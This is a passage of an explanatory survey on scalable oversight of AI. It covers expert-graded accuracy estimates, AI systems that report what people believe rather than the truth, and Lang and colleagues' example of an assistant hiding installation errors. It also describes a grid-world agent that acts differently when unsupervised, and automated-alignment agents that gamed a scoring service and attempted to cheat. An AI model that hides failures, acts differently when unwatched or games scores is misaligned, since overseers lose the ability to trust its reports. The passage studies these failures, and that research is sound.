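The accuracy estimate can be far off if experts exclude some wrong options more often than others. Suppose a model is wrong on 18% of four-option questions and always picks the most tempting wrong option when it errs. If experts exclude that option a third of the time, as the estimate assumes, h is 6% and the estimate is 82%, which is correct. If they exclude it only 10% of the time, h falls to 1.8% and the estimate rises to 94.6%. If they exclude it half the time, the estimate falls to 73%.

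Asking experts at random doesn't prevent this if they may answer "I don't know", because they are likely to be unsure about tempting options more often than absurd ones. The recorded exclusions will then contain too few tempting options. Experts can also be confident and wrong. If they reject the correct option 5% of the time, regardless of what the model chose, the estimate in the example falls to about 78%.

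### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

Suppose we ask two AI systems whether programs are safe to run. One reports the truth, and the other reports what a person would believe after examining the program. On programs that people can check properly, the two systems give the same answers and earn perfect grades. If people can check 20% of the programs and would be wrong about 30% of the rest, the truthful system makes no errors, while the other is wrong about 24% of all programs.

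More checks of the same kind can't distinguish a system that reports the truth from one that reports what people believe. Consistency checks will help only if people's beliefs about different programs contradict each other. Training may even favour the system that reports beliefs, because it matches every label people give, including the wrong ones. If people mislabel 2% of the programs they check, the truthful system matches only 98% of the labels.

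Burns and colleagues warn that it may be harder to keep a model from imitating human supervisors than it was in their weak-to-strong experiments, where small models supervised larger ones. A model trained on human writing has probably learned a great deal about what people believe, but the larger models in those experiments may have learned little about the small models' mistakes.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when people compare an AI system's actions but see only part of the situation. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose half of all installations fail, and that a successful installation is worth 1, leaving the computer alone 0, a failure with a visible error −1, and a hidden failure −2 because the user discovers it later. When no message appears, people think there is an 80% chance that the assistant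 did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so they value this outcome at −0.4.

| What the assistant does | Value people assign | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | −0.4 | 0 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0 | 0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Training on people's preferences would select the third policy, which is the worst. This can happen without the assistant intending to deceive anyone, because hiding errors gets better feedback.

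Lang and colleagues proved a general result. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs the value people assign to it from what they see. If O is the average amount by which they overestimate its results and U the average amount by which they underestimate them, then

J_obs = J + O − U

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest J_obs, but another policy has a higher J. The trained policy must then have a larger O − U than the better one. Either people overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or people underestimate it less, which they call *overjustification* because the policy gives up some true value to make a better impression. For instance, an assistant might fill the screen with logs to show that it is working, which wastes the user's time.

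The proof assumes that a given sequence of events always looks the same to human evaluators, and that they tend to prefer whatever they believe is better. The researchers expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad as those that arise under these assumptions. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved would assign the right average value, but would have little need to observe the policy.

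Developers can interpret human feedback better if they know what the evaluators believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know about this mistake, they can treat the evaluators' approval as evidence that people value grasping the ball, and reward the hand only when it actually grasps the ball.

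Whether people's feedback reveals what they value depends on how varied their beliefs about the work are. Suppose they value two features of the work at a and b, and score the work by adding the values of the features they believe are present. If they always believe that both features are present or neither is, their feedback reveals a + b but not the two values separately. The value of a policy that provides only the first feature then remains unknown, however much feedback people give. If they sometimes believe that only the first feature is present, their feedback also reveals a, and subtraction gives b. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this condition and propose using large AI models to estimate people's beliefs, which they leave to later experiments.

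### A grid world with few reliable episodes

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues tested what a policy learns when reliable feedback is rare. An agent moves on a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ends when it reaches either one. In supervised episodes, it earns 1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost. In the others, it earns 1 for either, as if the overseer couldn't tell them apart. The agent also sees a flag that shows whether the episode is supervised.

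The policy that earns the most reward goes to the diamond when the flag is on and to whichever object is easier to reach when it is off. A grader who has only the supervised episodes would give this policy a perfect mark. The flag explicitly indicates that an episode is supervised, which a model may infer when it recognises a test.

Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing, which controls which parts of a neural network each training example can change. In their test it did better than ordinary training and than discarding the unsupervised episodes. A later replication with 1% of episodes supervised found that early stopping, a much simpler remedy, did only slightly worse than gradient routing over eight runs. Performance under ordinary training peaked and then fell, and the replicators used half of the supervised episodes for training and the other half to choose which version of the policy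 to keep.

The episodes used to choose a policy were also supervised, so they couldn't directly reveal a policy that went to the ghost when the flag was off. Early stopping may have helped because the agent learned to reach the diamond before it learned to use the flag. If so, it might not help with a model that can already recognise supervision when training starts. The grid world is also unusually favourable because its supervised episodes are a random sample of all episodes, whereas the work that people can judge isn't a random sample of everything an AI system does.

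### The dispute over automated alignment research

Some AI developers plan to use AI agents for alignment research, including research on how to oversee later models. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. The research would have to produce an assessment of whether the next model is *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and they argue that people can't reliably check some of the judgements in that assessment.

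One such judgement is how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in use. Developers can't release a dangerous model to find out, so they rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty. Another is how to combine evidence from studies that share assumptions. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is about 10%.

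Human researchers face both problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on reviewers' approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. In physics, later experiments usually expose an error, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake.

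Bowkis and colleagues argue this point but do not measure it. They cite cases of models cheating or lying about impossible coding tasks, but people caught those. Measuring how many errors reviewers miss in agents' research would require research tasks with known answers, and the paper proposes building such tests.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the task of improving weak-to-strong training. The agents had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and a scoring service kept the correct answers hidden from them. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for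 problems whose results can be scored.

The 97% probably overstates how well the agents' methods work in general, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and keep the best score. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Tests on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no clear improvement.

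In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents trained models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and the best also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by human safety researchers, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. Another model reviewed about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are only substitutes for behaviour in real use and that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test.

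Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a position between the two. Much alignment research consists of experiments that resemble ordinary science. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, so Carlsmith is optimistic about evaluating these experiments. He thinks other kinds of alignment research may be especially difficult to evaluate.

Anthropic also says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less neat. Its results are therefore compatible with the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, which concerns research that, unlike Anthropic's, has no score. The two groups differ over how to extend automation to that kind of research. Wen and colleagues hope that a general method of weak-to-strong training would let them train agents for it. But researchers would have to choose that method by its results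 on tasks with hidden answers, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody could then directly measure whether it worked on research that can't be scored.
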